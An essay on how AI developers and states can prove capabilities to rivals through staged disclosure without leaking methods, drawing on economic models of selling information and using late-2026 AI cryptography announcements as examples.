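# Disclosing AI capabilities to a rival in stages: credibility gained, secrets leaked

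## The disclosure problem between rivals

A company or state sometimes wants a competitor to believe it has a capability, whether to deter an attack, make others take a warning seriously, or negotiate better terms. A sensible competitor will ask for evidence, but evidence that someone has a capability tends to show something about how to acquire it. In this disclosure problem, the party that reveals something about its capability (the *discloser*) needs to convince the competitor that learns from it (the *rival*) but would rather not help it catch up.

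AI developers faced this problem publicly on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with its competitor OpenAI. Researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wanted everyone who relies on that cryptography to replace it quickly, so they had to disclose that there was a problem, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described the problem as one of warning the public "without fueling panic or helping adversaries".

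### The paradox of selling information

Economists know a commercial version of this problem. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that competitive markets probably put too few resources into invention, partly because information is hard to sell. A buyer can't inspect it and then hand it back, as he could a car. He cannot tell what the information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost" and no longer needs to pay for it.

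Even if the owner sells the information, the first buyer can reproduce it for almost nothing and undercut the owner. The owner could instead keep the secret and exploit it alone, but others may be better at exploiting it.

Patent law offers some help, since an inventor with an enforceable patent can show the invention to anyone and sue those who copy it. Arrow thought this protection could only be partial, because using information in production reveals some of it, employees take it with them when they change firms, and an item of information has no sharp boundaries. Suppose that elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might require anyone who uses the metal for that purpose to pay. But a second inventor who hears of the result and starts testing chemically related metals is using the discovery too, and no realistic patent law would charge for that use.

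Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, illustrate the paradox with John Harrison, the eighteenth-century English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Harrison unveiled the clock to claim a very large reward. Once the officials had seen it, he had nothing left to withhold. They kept changing the conditions for payment, and he got his money only after forty years and the intervention of King George III. Non-disclosure agreements offer limited protection because the injured party has to detect the misuse, gather evidence and go to court, and would in principle have to watch every possible use of what it revealed.

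### A rival is not a buyer

A party that discloses to a rival wants the rival to hold a belief and act on it, rather than to pay a price. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts older models of crisis signalling to competition over powerful AI. In it, one state expects to gain a decisive advantage over another. The second state fears that the first will use the advantage to override its sovereignty, and may start a preventive war while it still can. The first state wants the second to believe that its sovereignty is safe. Although this belief concerns intentions rather than capabilities, the first state is in the discloser's position because it has nothing to sell and benefits by avoiding a war.

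In one respect this makes the problem easier than Arrow's. His seller loses the sale as soon as the buyer learns the information being sold. A discloser wants the rival to learn that its claim is true, but wants to hold back whatever else the proof would reveal. It can sometimes do both by choosing carefully what to show.

Disclosing to a rival is also riskier than disclosing to a buyer in other ways. A buyer who cheats fails to pay, but a rival can use what it learns against the discloser, and no court will punish it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine an American agent in the Soviet Union who wants to defect and sell the KGB a list of US agents' names. The KGB will not pay for names it has not verified, and will have no reason to pay once it has verified them. The agent cannot take the KGB to court. States are in the same position. In the conventional account of international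 politics, as Fearon describes it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), no higher power can threaten them with "jail".

AI companies in the same country have courts, contracts and trade-secret law, which cover stolen files and broken agreements. But a laboratory breaks no law if it reads a competitor's announcement and redirects its own research.

### Claims, evidence, methods, and three kinds of leakage

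A *claim* is what the discloser wants the rival to believe, the *evidence* is what supports it, and the *method* is how the discloser obtained the capability. How much a disclosure gives away depends on how closely the evidence is tied to the method, which varies widely.

Mathematics is a favourable case. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in the theory of computation that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the more famous P ≠ NP. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Both show that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger. Experts can check either proof line by line, and in doing so they learn a good deal about permanents but very little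 about how the companies trained their models. However, a proof does not establish how much of the work the machine did, so readers still depend on the company's word for that.

Codebreaking is less suited to staged disclosure, because the most direct evidence of a new attack on a cipher is a written account of the attack, which reveals the method.

*Leakage* is whatever the rival learns from a disclosure that helps it catch up with the discloser or counter it. *Existence leakage* is the knowledge that something can be done at all. Before the statement of 5 December, for example, a foreign codebreaking agency could only guess whether it was worth setting AI models to look for flaws in the cryptography now in use. Afterwards, the agency knew that two teams had looked separately and both had found something.

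*Progress leakage* occurs when a rival learns how far ahead the discloser is and where its effort goes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had privately told the US government that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. They had not cracked it, but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The article, which interstice (2026) copied onto the forum LessWrong the day it appeared, contains no usable technique, but a rival who reads it learns which companies lead, what they have been working on, and that they see computing power as the main obstacle.

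*Method leakage* occurs when a rival learns how the discloser achieved the capability. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind a new generation of encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of the papers describes new methods by which a quantum computer could attack two of those standards. Anthropic published the attack in full, which posed little risk because carrying it out would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. A research version of the company's model Claude found the results, but describing an attack does not reveal how to build the model that found it. Whether a disclosure leaks the method therefore depends on whether the capability in question is the attack or the model that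 finds attacks.

The boundaries between the kinds are soft, and a discloser can cross them by accident. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects US government communications, announced recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and urged a faster move to the new standards. For systems that could not switch yet, it recommended the strongest algorithms from a list dating from 2015. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reasoned that whatever was on the old list must have survived the discovery. The NSA had dropped a widely used size of elliptic-curve cryptography when it drew up that list. From this and other public posts, Wang concluded that the weakness was in elliptic curves, and suspected that the agency had known for a decade. The suspicion about the NSA is speculation,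 and the companies' statement the next day named no algorithm. But if Wang is right about elliptic curves, the NSA also told attackers where to look when it gave defenders sensible advice.

### Why a rival discounts assertion

The simplest way to limit leakage is to say very little and offer no proof. A discloser who makes such a *bare assertion* is asking the rival to take its word, whereas the rival can check *verifiable evidence* for itself. That week's events included an example of each. Outside cryptographers could read the lattice papers, and they judged almost at once that the attack was not practical. For the findings of 5 December, they have the word of two companies and the US government's endorsement, which will not count for much with a government that regards the United States as a party to the contest.

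A rival has reason to doubt what a state says about its own strength and resolve, because states have private information about both and incentives to misrepresent it. This is the standard explanation, and it comes from Fearon's article on why rational states fight wars even when both would do better to settle and avoid the losses of fighting. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise or avoid looking like the aggressor.

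Suppose one state is deciding how much of a disputed territory to seize, and its rival can first announce how hard it would fight. If a fierce announcement made the first state seize less, the rival would make one whatever its real intentions. The announcement would therefore carry no information, and the first state would have good reason to ignore it.

A true statement can therefore fail as badly as a false one. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister accurately warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little in Berlin.

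The war of 1904 between Japan and Russia is closer to the problem of disclosing a capability. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked immediately. His estimate was better grounded, because he had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region and first-hand knowledge of a decade of Japanese military reform. Fearon notes that most historians of the war think Japan would have accepted a compromise. Russia might have offered one if it had known the real odds. But Japanese announcements about the quality of Japanese troops would have gained no *credibility*, meaning the probability that the rival assigns to the claim, because Russia had no reason to believe them. Explaining how Japan planned to win would have been more persuasive, but it would have leaked too much and made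 the plan less likely to work.

A state can make its claims of strength credible by sending a signal too costly for a weaker state to want to send, such as mobilising an army. Fearon warns that such signals can themselves raise the risk of war. Verifiable evidence filters out bluffers because they cannot produce it. For example, a company without a proof of VP ≠ VNP cannot publish one, however much it spends.

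Better evidence would not remove every obstacle to a bargain between rivals, however. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same analysis to states racing for AI more capable than humans, and puts more weight on Fearon's other explanation for war, that states cannot commit to keeping a bargain. On that view, a state could be fully convinced of its rival's lead and still be unable to trust the rival's promises once that lead had grown.

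### Disclosing in steps that nobody can take back

*Staged disclosure* means revealing evidence of a capability in small steps, with the option to stop after each. A developer might begin by announcing a result. If the rival doubts it, the developer could let outside experts set problems for the model, then publish some of the answers, and describe the technique only if the rival still isn't convinced. The developer hopes the rival will believe the claim before the steps that reveal the most. Similarly, the owner of a secret can sell it to a buyer in pieces, collecting payment along the way.

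Whether staged disclosure works depends first on whether credibility grows faster than leakage. If each step does more to help the rival catch up than to convince it that the capabilities are real, splitting the disclosure into smaller steps will not solve the problem.

A reputation for honesty, meaning a record of claims later found true, might replace the protection that no court will enforce. Arrow observed that a buyer who cannot inspect information may judge it by the average value of similar information in the past, and Fearon allows in a footnote that announcements can carry weight when the parties meet often enough in similar circumstances. Something similar happened in November 2026, when people speculated that AI companies had broken deployed cryptography. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) felt "forced to take such rumors seriously", partly because so many earlier rumours about the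 companies' mathematics had turned out to be correct. This kind of credibility is hard to control. Martin reports that false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption system, also spread on social media in the same weeks.

The order of disclosures matters because a disclosure cannot be undone. Harrison could not threaten to take his design back. People cannot choose to forget, as Schlegel and Sun point out, and a computer that is supposed to delete something may have kept a hidden copy. The discloser can still lose the credibility it gained. A rival that catches it in one exaggeration may stop believing the rest, but will still know everything it learned.

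So the order of the steps matters. A discloser that starts with a modest demonstration may never have to go further, but one that starts with the method has nothing left to protect by stopping. The number of steps matters too, though it is harder to say whether more is better. More steps give the discloser more chances to watch the rival and stop, but they also give the rival more fragments to piece together, as Wang did with an advisory and some public posts.

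The cryptography disclosures of that week came in stages, but with little thought given to their order. According to Caputo and colleagues, the lattice papers came out on Monday. On Wednesday, the NSA called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, backed by eight technology companies, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two companies did not confirm what they had found until Saturday. In the meantime, cryptocurrencies plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. The audience was alarmed before it had an explanation, and later statements could not undo that.

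A leak can't be undone, but its harm need not last, because a secret loses its value once the rival would have found it unaided. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this point in their joint statement, arguing that American laboratories are not the only ones and that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. The discloser's real loss is the time that the disclosure saves the rival. To estimate that, the discloser would need to know how close the rival already is to the same discovery, which the rival has its own reasons to hide.

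## Selling a secret piece by piece

Economists have mostly studied staged disclosure as a way for the owner of a secret to get paid. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) built one of the main models, in *Selling Information*, after Skrzypacz had a bad experience with a potential client. Villano (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that a company looking for help with advertising had invited Skrzypacz and two colleagues to discuss a consulting job. They spent a whole day with the company and never heard from it again. Skrzypacz felt that it "just took our ideas".

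In the model, a firm is considering an agent for a project but does not know whether she is competent. She can prove that she is, but the firm may refuse to pay once it has the proof. She is selling a belief about her own ability, which is also the kind of belief a discloser wants its rival to hold.

The proposed remedy is to split the proof into tests and sell them separately, leaving the firm free to stop after any of them. Hörner and Skrzypacz show when the agent does best by giving away part of the information at the start and selling the rest "in dribs and drabs". She still captures only part of the information's value unless she can bring in a third party.

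### Why the first test is free

A simple example, which is not one of theirs, shows how this can work. A firm must decide whether to build a product on a consultant's advice. It will gain 100 if she is competent and lose 100 if she is not, and it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she is competent. It would lose 60 on average by building, so for now it doesn't build. A competent consultant passes every test, while an impostor passes some by luck, and fewer as they get harder. The firm pays before each test, because it would have no reason to pay afterwards.

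Suppose the consultant sells a single test that is hard enough to show whether she is competent. The firm has a 20 per cent chance of finding her competent and going on to earn 100, so it will pay at most 20 for the test. An impostor would receive the same payment before failing.

Suppose she begins with an easier test that an impostor passes one time in four. Of every hundred consultants, the twenty competent ones pass, and so do twenty of the eighty impostors, so a pass raises the firm's confidence to 50 per cent. The firm would not have paid for this test, because building would only break even after a pass and would lose money after a fail. But after a pass it will pay 50 for a test that settles the question, so giving away the first test raises the competent consultant's income from 20 to 50.

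She can earn more by splitting the paid test as well. If she passes an intermediate test that an impostor would pass one time in three, the firm's confidence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and building then earns 50 on average. The firm sees a two-in-three chance that she will pass, so it will pay 33 for the test. The final test is then worth 25, because it raises the firm's average gain from 50 to 75. If she keeps dividing the tests, her total approaches 100 × ln 2, or about 69.

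| How the consultant sells the proof | A competent consultant earns | An impostor earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| One full test | 20 | 20 |
| A free test, then one full test | 50 | 12.5 |
| A free test, then two paid tests | 58 | 10 |
| A free test, then very many small ones | 69 | 8 |
| Full test, with the fee held by a trusted third party | 100 | 0 |

Without a third party, the seller never earns 100, because the firm can stop buying and act on what it has already learned. Once it is 75 per cent confident, it could build straight away and expect to gain 50, so she can charge only for what further information would add to that 50.

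The firm expects to pay 20 in every row of the table, so staging brings in no extra money on average. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, point out that the same is true in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model, where the seller is indifferent between selling gradually and selling everything at once before she knows whether she is competent. Staging moves money from impostors to competent sellers, because most impostors drop out before they have collected much. That is encouraging for a developer with a real capability, which needs a way to separate itself from developers that are bluffing.

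In the last row, the firm deposits 100 with a third party both sides trust, who releases the money only if the consultant passes, so an impostor gets nothing and a competent consultant gets the full value of her proof. Rivals seldom have such a third party. Sealed computation is an attempt to replace one with hardware that checks a secret without showing it to anyone.

Free samples can also raise a seller's expected revenue when buyer and seller start with different beliefs. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez give the example of a manager deciding whether to update a firewall. He gains 1 if he chooses correctly and is already 90 per cent sure what to do, so he would pay only 1/10 for a test that settled the matter. The seller thinks the odds are even. She offers a free test that will either confirm the manager's view or leave him at fifty-fifty, in which case he will pay 1/2 for a full answer. The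 manager sees a one-in-five chance that the free test will leave him unsure, but the seller puts it at five in nine. She therefore expects to earn 5/18, nearly three times the 1/10 from a single sale. When the two start with the same beliefs, selling in sequence gains her nothing in this model. A discloser that knows its rival underrates it is in the seller's position, and has reason to offer a first demonstration free.

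### The last instalment

Instalments also limit what either side can lose to a cheat. Suppose a secret is worth 100 to a buyer, and the seller can divide it into ten parts worth 10 each. She risks 100 if she hands over the whole secret before being paid, but only 10 if she hands over one part and waits for payment. A buyer who then defaults gives up the other nine parts. If the buyer pays for each part first, he risks 10 instead.

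A buyer who pays after each delivery has no reason to pay for the tenth and last part, because the seller has nothing left to withhold. If the seller foresees this and keeps the tenth part back, the ninth becomes the last, and the buyer has no reason to pay for that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier part, so the sale never begins.

Payment in advance can prevent this if the seller loses nothing by telling the secret. Once she has the tenth payment, she gains nothing by withholding the tenth part. As long as the buyer expects her to deliver it when she has no reason not to, he will pay for it, and the nine earlier sales can go ahead too.

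But telling a competitor something useful harms the seller. *Selling Information in Games with Externalities* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2025) defines the seller's profit as the payment minus the harm she suffers when a competitor becomes better informed. In the paper's simple games, competing firms will not share information without payment.

In the ten-part example, suppose the seller loses 2 with each part she discloses because her lead shrinks. Selling the whole secret would still leave the two sides 80 better off in total. But once the buyer has paid for the tenth part, the seller saves 2 by keeping it. The buyer expects this and refuses to pay. With no tenth sale to come, the seller would also keep the ninth part after being paid for it, and so on back to the first. Even this small loss therefore prevents the whole trade, and having the buyer pay after receiving each part would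 not restore it.

The argument depends on both sides knowing which part is the last. Suppose instead that the parts never run out, with the first worth 10 and each later one worth a tenth less than the one before. Together they are still worth 100. If the buyer pays after delivery, the seller can charge 90 per cent of each part's value. When he owes 9 for the first part, the later parts are worth 90 to him and he will pay 81 for them. If he defaulted, he would save 9 but lose that surplus of 9, so he gains nothing by defaulting. The seller eventually collects 90. This works even if disclosure costs her something, because there is always another part to sell. But it requires a secret that she can divide indefinitely and a patient buyer.

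A little enforcement would also help. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) studies a master who sells knowledge to an apprentice with no money. In return, the apprentice works long hours for little or no wage, and he may walk away at any time. He stays for the knowledge he has not yet received, which Fudenberg and Rayo describe as a graduation prize. A large final piece can therefore keep a buyer from leaving if he is confident of getting it. This works even if the master is bound only one period at a time, to teach the agreed amount at the end of the period if the apprentice has done the agreed work.

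Here too, the seller may give away some knowledge at the start, but never later. In Garicano and Rayo (2017), *Relational knowledge transfers*, the firm's most profitable plan is to train the novice for free until he can produce 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the efficient output, then have him work in exchange for the remaining knowledge. In one version of Fudenberg and Rayo's model, the apprenticeship lasts 1/r years, where r is the annual interest rate, or twenty years at 5 per cent.

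### Threatening to tell someone else

Anton and Yao describe two other ways to be paid for an idea that the law does not protect. In *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994), an inventor with little money reveals the whole invention to one firm before they have a contract. The firm could then use it without paying, but it will pay to stop the inventor from telling a competitor.

Suppose the invention would earn 100 for a firm that had it alone, and 30 for each of two firms that shared it. The competitor would pay up to about 30 to learn it. If the first firm offers much less, the inventor does better by selling to the competitor, so the threat is credible. The first firm pays roughly 30 and keeps 70. Revealing everything removes any doubt about the invention's quality, and the inventor still earns a sizeable share of its value.

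Anton and Yao call this their blackmail model. It would be hard to use between rival AI developers. The inventor in the model does not compete with either firm, but a developer that told its secret to a second competitor would hurt its own position as well as the first competitor's. The payments also depend on the firms' profits, and Anton and Yao assume that contracts can refer to those profits and courts can observe them.

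Selling a secret in small parts does not stop the buyer from reselling each part. *Reselling Information* (2020) analyses markets in which every buyer can become a seller, and finds that the original owner captures little of the value unless the parties use a token scheme to collect payments before the information changes hands.

### Showing part to prove the rest

The second approach is closer to staged disclosure. In Anton and Yao (2002), *The Sale of Ideas*, the seller reveals part of an idea to two competing buyers, who infer how much she is holding back and bid for the rest. She also puts up a *bond*, money she loses if the winning buyer's product earns nothing.

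A disclosure can be a signal because nobody can reveal more than they know. But a seller could reveal nearly everything and pretend to know much more. The bond discourages this because, if the withheld part is worthless, the product is more likely to fail and she is more likely to lose the money.

The model measures know-how by the probability that a buyer's product will succeed. A buyer earns a prize only if its product succeeds and the other buyer's fails. Suppose the prize is 100, each buyer has a 20 per cent chance of success without help, and the seller's full idea would raise it to 60 per cent. By Anton and Yao's formula, a seller with a bond of 10 reveals enough to bring both buyers up to 40 per cent, then sells the rest to one of them for an expected 20. With a bond of 5, she has to bring them up to 50 per cent and earns only 10. With no bond, she reveals everything and earns nothing.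 As the bond approaches 20, she reveals almost nothing of use and earns close to 40, the full value of her idea.

In this model, the seller's wealth substitutes for extra disclosure. A poor or unaccountable discloser has to reveal more to be believed than one that would visibly suffer if its claim turned out false. Securities law may provide something like a bond, since a listed company can face penalties for lying to its investors, but a secret state programme has nothing comparable.

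The order of sale can also provide a bond. In Anton and Yao (2005), *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, the law protects only one portion of an invention. The seller earns more by selling the protected portion first than by selling both together, because she can put the proceeds at risk in the second sale and so needs to reveal less of the unprotected portion. The buyer who won the first sale has an advantage in the second, which weakens the bidding, but in the model the seller's extra wealth matters more.

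Some secrets may never be sold. In *Little patents and big secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) find that when legal protection is weak, innovators protect their large inventions mainly by secrecy. If AI developers behave the same way, rivals will see more evidence about minor advances than about major ones.

### What the listener has to promise

In these models the seller mostly worries about payment. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) examines what a decision-maker must promise an expert before she will tell him everything she knows. The decision-maker, such as an investor, chooses a plan that affects them both. The expert, such as his broker, knows of options and risks that the investor can't yet describe, and she decides how much to reveal.

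In one example, the investor would choose an asset that yields him 3 and the broker 2. If the broker explains how exchange rates affect his choices, he can write a plan that yields him 5 but leaves her with 1, so she says nothing. But if he first commits to the original plan and agrees to replace it only with her consent, she can safely explain. With these payoffs, the best plan that leaves her no worse off yields him 4 and her 3, so both gain.

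She can gain even more by revealing what she knows in stages. In a second example, the investor does not know about that asset either, and his starting plan yields him 2 and her nothing. If she revealed everything at once, she would end up with 1. Instead, she tells him about the asset first, which secures her 2, and explains exchange rates in the next round. She finishes with 3, because each round guarantees her at least what she secured in the one before.

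Piermont proves that commitment of this kind is enough to secure full revelation, and that no scheme can guarantee full revelation without it. Any scheme that reliably gets the expert to tell everything has the same results as one in which the old plan stands until she agrees to change it. Piermont doubts that a politician drafting legislation could credibly give a scientific adviser such a veto over each new draft.

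A rival's promise would be less credible than the politician's. Before each step, the rival would have to commit not to use what it was about to learn to the discloser's disadvantage, and nobody could enforce that commitment. Full revelation between rivals is therefore unrealistic. Partial revelation requires less trust and can help build it. In Xu (2021), *A model of gradual information disclosure*, a financial expert deals with an investor who may be a reliable partner or may betray her. Disclosing gradually reduces the hold that a disloyal investor has over her, and she learns from his conduct along the way whether he is reliable.

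### How well AI capabilities fit

To sell a secret gradually, the discloser needs evidence that she can divide. The formal models tend to assume that she has it. In *NDAI Agreements*, for instance, Stephenson and colleagues represent a secret as a quantity between 0 and 1. The seller can reveal any portion of it, but the buyer can seize whatever she reveals. Solved problems are close to being this divisible, since a developer can release them one at a time, much as the consultant sells her tests.

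Existence leakage can't be divided in the same way, because a rival that becomes convinced something is possible learns nearly all of that fact at once, usually at the start. The consultant's free test was harmless because the firm could not profit from the result without buying more, whereas a rival codebreaking agency can start its own search immediately. So the part that is safest for a consultant to give away may be the most damaging for an AI developer to reveal.

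It is also unclear what a rival would give in return for each piece. It could offer a disclosure of its own, which raises separate problems. Often, though, the discloser wants the rival to change its behaviour, and many such changes cannot be made in small steps. A state considering a preventive war, for example, cannot call off a tenth of it after each demonstration. Commercial access to AI models fits the theory much better, because customers pay according to how much they use a model that runs on the company's computers, and the company can cut off anyone who stops paying. But those customers are buying the model's answers, and the company never plans to hand over the method behind them.

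The remaining condition is that no single piece should be decisive, which largely depends on what the discloser is revealing. In a long series of solved problems, no one answer completes the capability. But a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that the model runs on, are of little use in part, so the rival gains the capability only when it has the complete file.

Methods are often more like the combination of a safe. A buyer who has eight of ten digits has only a hundred combinations left to try, so he will stop paying and try them. The seller has given the secret away before selling the last digit, and may not know at which digit it happened, because that depends on how quickly the buyer can search. Similarly, a hint about an attack on a cipher might mean little to one laboratory but be all that another needs.

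The rival's own research also makes a staged sale harder. In Fudenberg and Rayo's model, the master can teach slowly because the apprentice has no other source of knowledge. An AI developer's rivals are working on the same problems, so a secret released over several years may be worthless before the final instalment. If the developer releases it faster, in fewer and larger pieces, each one puts more at risk.

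The seller in the ten-part example has to hand over the tenth part to earn the full price, and the prospect of that last exchange undoes the earlier ones. A developer that only wants to be believed has an advantage over the seller because it can leave the last exchange out of its plan. It then needs the rival to respond to evidence alone, and it has to accept that the rival may take the evidence and give nothing back.

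## Trading disclosures with a competitor

Competitors rarely sell each other secrets, but they sometimes swap them. For example, an engineer at one steel company calls an engineer at another about a troublesome furnace, gets good advice, and owes a favour in return. Each side discloses to a rival, and the favour replaces payment by instalment. It isn't obvious why either would answer truthfully, since useful advice strengthens a competitor.

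### Ideas that build on each other

Economists have modelled such a swap as a conversation between two competing firms. The first has an idea for making a product more cheaply and may share it with the second. If it does, the second has some chance of improving on the idea and may share the improvement in return. Neither firm can have the next idea without hearing the last one, so the exchange ends when one of them fails to find an improvement.

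That dependence keeps the firms honest. When each idea builds on the last, a firm that misleads its competitor gets no more ideas from it. If each firm could come up with its next idea regardless of what the other told it, a firm would do best to pass on something plausible but useless, because its competitor would keep supplying real ideas and would not discover the deception until the conversation was over.

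Suppose a product costs $100 to make and customers will pay no more than $100. The first idea cuts the cost by $10, the second by $9, and each later one by a tenth less than the one before. A firm that hears an idea has a 50 per cent chance of improving on it. The two firms compete for 30 per cent of their customers, and each of the other 70 per cent can buy from only one of them.

If the first firm keeps its idea secret, it earns $10 per customer. If it shares the idea, it earns nothing from the 30 per cent of customers that both firms compete for, because two firms with the same costs will undercut each other until the profit is gone. But the conversation will cut its costs by about $18 per customer on average, and it keeps that saving on the other 70 per cent. This averages $12.70 across all its customers, so the firm shares. If the two competed for 60 per cent of their customers, sharing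 would earn only $7.30 per customer and the firm would stay silent.

In general, the firms keep talking if *p* × *b* is at least θ, where *p* is the chance of improving on an idea, *b* is the value of each idea relative to the one before, and θ is the share of customers they compete for. In the example, *p* × *b* is 0.45, so they keep talking if they compete for no more than 45 per cent of their customers.

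The condition is the same at every stage because later ideas are worth less, but the advantage of keeping one secret shrinks too. Neither firm can tell in advance which idea will be the last, so the exchange does not unravel backwards as a sale in ten parts does. It ends when one firm runs out of ideas, after an average of two ideas in the example.

Rival AI developers fit this model poorly. Those that sell similar AI systems to the same customers have a large overlap. For states that care only about being ahead, the overlap is effectively total. Since *p* × *b* is always less than 1, no exchange between them can meet the condition. A large laboratory can also build on its own ideas, so it has less to lose by misleading a competitor.

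### Trading when one side must lose

Competitors can trade information even when one side is certain to lose by it. Blume and Park (2022), in *Quid pro quo*, imagine two journalists from competing publishers who both want to name the factory behind a chemical spill. Each has narrowed the search to two suspects, and they know that exactly one factory is on both lists. Suppose a scoop is worth 3 to either journalist, being scooped is worth −1, and accusing the wrong factory is worth −10.

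One journalist has two suspects on her list and shows the other journalist one of the names. Half the time it is on his list too, so he publishes and she loses 1. Otherwise he stays silent, so she infers that the culprit is her other suspect, publishes, and gains 3. On average she gains 1 by disclosing, whereas she would lose 3.5 by guessing.

If the lists are longer, the journalists take turns. In the equilibrium that Blume and Park construct for equally informed rivals, one journalist reveals a single name, and then they alternate, revealing two names at a time. Longer lists take more rounds. If the lists differ in length, the journalist with the longer one, who knows less, discloses proportionally more.

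Patient rivals can keep exchanging names until one of them finds the answer, whatever lists they start with, provided that winning is worth at least twice what losing costs. A state that expected to lose its independence by coming second would not meet that condition. The model also assumes that the journalists can withhold names but not lie about them, and that both know their lists together contain the answer. Two laboratories working on an open problem could seldom be sure that they had the answer between them.

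### A partner with something to hide

A participant may also hold a secret that would turn the conversation to its advantage. For example, two firms might be designing a technical standard together while one has an unannounced patent on part of it, which becomes more valuable as the other firm contributes more.

Ganglmair and Tarantino (2014), in *Conversation With Secrets*, show that the possibility of such a secret can end the exchange. The holder will sometimes reveal it voluntarily to stop the other side from walking away. A participant with no secret can't offer this reassurance and stops the conversation. Competition between the two makes early disclosure more likely and the conversation harder to sustain.

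AI developers could easily face the same difficulty. A laboratory suspected of hiding a much stronger model can show competitors the model if it exists, but has nothing to show them if it doesn't. They may then go on believing that their own contributions are being used to improve a hidden model.

### Small first stakes and the patient exploiter

A discloser who starts with something minor can learn whether a partner is reliable while little is at stake, as in Xu's model of the expert and the investor. Watson developed the theory of "starting small" in papers from 1999 and 2002, and *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) extends it.

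In their model, one party decides in each period how much to entrust to a partner. If the partner cooperates, both gain an amount equal to the stake and the relationship continues. If he betrays her, he gains some multiple of the stake, she loses, and the relationship ends. In one example, cooperating forever at full stakes is worth about 10.5 times one period's stake, so a partner who could gain less than that by betraying her can be trustworthy. About 38 per cent of partners are of this kind. The others could gain between 11.5 and 30 times the stake, and she cannot tell in advance which kind she has.

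A partner who intends to betray the other side has a reason to cooperate for now if he expects the stakes to rise. Suppose the current stake is 100 and a gain loses about 10 per cent of its value with each period of delay. A partner who can take 30 times the stake would get 3,000 by betraying immediately. If he waits one period, he earns 100 for cooperating and can then take 30 times the next stake, so he will wait if that stake is above about 107. A partner who can take only 11.5 times the stake will wait if the next one is above about 101.

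She must therefore raise the stakes slowly to make exploiters leave early. She can raise them by nearly 7 per cent a period while she is screening out the partners with the most to gain, but by less than 1 per cent when the only exploiters left are the mildest, who are the hardest to expose.

She also has to resist raising the stakes too quickly. If every exploiter left after the first small test, she would know that any remaining partner was trustworthy and would want to go straight to full stakes. Exploiters who foresaw this would pass the first test and wait to exploit her when the stakes were higher. One equilibrium in the example takes thirty periods to reach full stakes. At one exchange a month, that would be two and a half years, a long time in AI development.

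Trustworthy partners, however rare, can establish lasting cooperation if they start slowly enough. This is encouraging for staged disclosure, but a rival's good behaviour over the first few small disclosures is weak evidence of what it will do with a large one.

Laboratory experiments give some support to starting small. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson paired strangers for two rounds of a game in which each could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, but the split between rounds varied. Pairs earned the most when 40 per cent of the stakes were in the first round. Players who could choose the split moved towards this one as they played more games with new partners, and they earned more from it than players who had it assigned by a computer.

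In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned groups to start at high stakes, jump from low to high, or rise gradually. Hua and Watson report that groups whose stakes rose gradually cooperated more. But this was a "weakest-link" game, in which nobody gains by holding back when everyone else contributes, so it tested whether people could coordinate rather than whether they could resist exploiting each other. Also, in a two-round game, someone who plans to exploit the others never has to wait long.

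### How steelmakers trade know-how

The best-known field evidence comes from American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven firms, mostly by telephone, about what they developed and whom they told. He chose the four largest producers, picked six others at random from an industry list, and then added Quanex, a Houston firm that some of the managers had named as an exception.

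All ten of the original firms said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept accounts, but managers expected a return. At Bayou Steel, the amount exchanged depended on "what the other guy knows". Only Quanex did not trade.

An engineer asked for information would judge how much it mattered to the firm's competitive position and how useful the caller might be later. Von Hippel models this decision with two quantities. *R* is what a firm earns from a piece of know-how when its trading partner also has it, and Δ*R* is the extra the firm earns by keeping the know-how from that partner.

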